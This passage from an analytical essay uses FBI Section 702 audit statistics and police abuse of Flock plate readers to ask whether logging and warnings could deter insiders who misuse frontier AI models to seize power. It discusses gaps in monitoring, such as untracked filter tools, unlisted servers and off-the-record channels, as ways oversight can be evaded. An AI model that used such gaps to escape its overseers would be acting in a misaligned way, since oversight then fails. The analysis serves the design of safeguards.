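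Other changes came at almost the same time. In 2021 the FBI began excluding Section 702 data from searches unless the user chose to include it, and requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. In 2022 it required approval for searches about politicians and journalists, and in 2023 it introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. In April 2024 Congress required approval for nearly every search about an American and an audit of each one within 180 days.

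| Period | Main rules in force | Share of searches that complied | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2021 and 2022 reforms | Reason chosen from a list or typed | About 82% | FBI's audit office |
| After those reforms | Typed facts, data excluded by default, approval for large batches | 96% | FBI's audit office |
| 2023 | The same, plus penalties | About 98% | Justice Department |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Approval for nearly every search about an American | 98.6% | Justice Department |
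| Published March 2026 | The same | 98.9% | Justice Department |

The first two figures come from the FBI, which called the change a 14% improvement (apparently meaning percentage points). The 2023 figure is from the Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~98% Query Compliance Rate*, and the latest is from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The figures cover different samples, and the last two include only searches about Americans, so they are not directly comparable. The FBI set up its audit office in late 2020, after it had started asking for reasons, so even the lowest figure probably reflects some use of the list. No official rate seems to exist for the years before that.

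Compliance clearly improved, but the causes are hard to separate. The inspector general considered several reforms effective, including requirements for lawyers' approval and typed reasons, but declined to conclude from one year of data that the problems were over. Part of the trouble had been that the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about the rule itself. According to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes*, their lawyers often differed over basic definitions.

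The number of searches fell even more steeply. Newsday (2025) gives the official totals as 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, and Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 7,413 for 2025. Supporters of the 2024 law credit its reforms. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, whose authors want a warrant requirement, offers other explanations:

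- The total fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to around 200,000 after the FBI stopped including the data by default. Staff had often searched it without meaning to.
- The FBI then changed how it counts. The newer figures approximate the number of Americans searched for, which is lower than the number of searches.
- Some staff used a filter tool that let them pick out Americans' messages without creating a record of a search. The Justice Department learned of it in August 2024, and it stayed in use until early 2025, so the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown.
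- FBI employees told the inspector general of "audit fatigue", in which people avoid even proper searches because of the paperwork and the fear of discipline.

The filter tool matters most for an AI company because, for months, the official compliance rate covered only the searches that the system recognised as searches. An AI company's access log would have a similar gap if it recorded all access to listed servers but missed an unlisted test server.

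These records are better evidence of mistakes than of deterrence. In the year after the 2024 law, 68 of the 127 faulty searches broke the legal standard. Of those 68, 37 were typing errors, 13 lacked a filter that should have narrowed the search, and only 18 lacked sufficient facts. These figures would not include searches by a dishonest agent who gave a plausible reason for them.

The FBI replaced its list with typed reasons, the opposite of Flock's change, but at the FBI a lawyer checks the facts before nearly every search about an American, and an auditor checks them again afterwards. This is feasible because there were only about 25 such searches a day. The hypothetical AI company could check its entries involving access to weights in the same way, since there are about 100 a day, but it could not check two million prompts.

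### From snoopers to people who want power

Hospital and police snoopers are numerous, their motives are petty, and most of them fear for their jobs. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a person holds back if

p × S > B

where p is the chance of punishment, S is what the punishment would cost the person, and B is the benefit of the offence. Suppose a look at an ex-partner's medical record is worth $100 to a nurse whose job is worth $100,000. A 0.1% chance of dismissal should then be enough to deter the nurse. The hospital staff who went back to the same record presumably thought that their chance was even lower, or didn't think about it at all. The email put that right for almost everyone.

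All three quantities are different for someone who wants to use a frontier model to seize power. The benefit is enormous. Punishment can deter them only if it would come before the plan succeeds, because afterwards they could appoint the prosecutors. An executive may also control the reviewers' pay and promotion, which makes any punishment less likely. After a warning email, such a person might just be more careful, for example by moving to one of the off-the-record channels described earlier.

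No hospital or police study covers anyone like this. The closest cases involve heads of police agencies, who run the organisation that would normally punish them. The Braselton chief had no superior in his own force, and his victim asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Flock's audit tool alerts police supervisors, so it is of little use when the suspect is the most senior supervisor.

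In Jerome County, Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the state attorney general, according to his successor. It isn't clear whether he knew of the complaint. He said he was testing the system's reliability. He resigned months later and faced no charges. In Milwaukee, investigators found that an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock had misused it himself, and prosecutors have charged him.

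These cases are anecdotes, and chiefs who stayed honest because of the log would not make the news. But the cases fit the argument that fear of punishment works poorly on the people who administer it. The 2024 law on FBI searches addresses this problem by barring political appointees from approving the most sensitive searches. The law did not protect the FBI's audit office, which had more than a dozen vacancies and learned in March 2025 that it would lose its separate status and that its head's post would be eliminated.

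An AI company could measure how its ordinary offenders react to warnings. To detect an effect as large as the hospital's, it would need about 20 offenders in each group. A company with 3,000 staff, 1% of whom misused a model each year, would have enough after 16 months. It couldn't run the same experiment on would-be usurpers, because there may be only one in a decade.

### Whether helpers can be deterred

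Even a committed executive probably needs helpers, such as an engineer to retrain the model or an administrator to hide the job. These helpers could lose their careers and would gain much less from success than the executive would, so they are more like the hospital staff than the executive is.

The chance that someone reports a plan depends heavily on how many helpers it needs. If a plan needs ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If the log makes each of them twice as likely to report, the chance rises to 89%. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the figures fall to 27% and 49%. Real helpers are not independent, since an executive will choose loyal ones and ask them in private.

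The police cases give mixed support. The investigator in Virginia faced charges because colleagues spoke up. But the Florida officer who saw the plate on his colleague's screen gave him a friendly warning, and the affidavit quoted by 404 Media does not say that he told a superior at that point. The chief of police in Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife, who was seeking a protection order against him. His deputy allegedly tracked her too, and both resigned. In San Jose, an officer lost his job for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. The deputy and the San Jose officer allegedly took these risks for a boss or an acquaintance, with no prospect of gaining national power.

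The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who help with misuse without knowing it. *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) includes the case of an officer whom prosecutors charged in September 2026 with using a colleague's Flock login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. An engineer at an AI company might likewise run a fine-tuning job for an executive, believing it is a safety test.

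A message sent soon after the event could influence both kinds of helper. If an engineer starts an unusual fine-tuning job on an executive's instructions, the outside custodian could write the same evening to ask what it is for and who requested it. An innocent engineer would learn that something may be wrong, and a nervous one would have a chance to back out before the next step. The executive can promise to protect the engineer from company discipline, but not from a prosecutor who already has the engineer's name and a dated question from the custodian.
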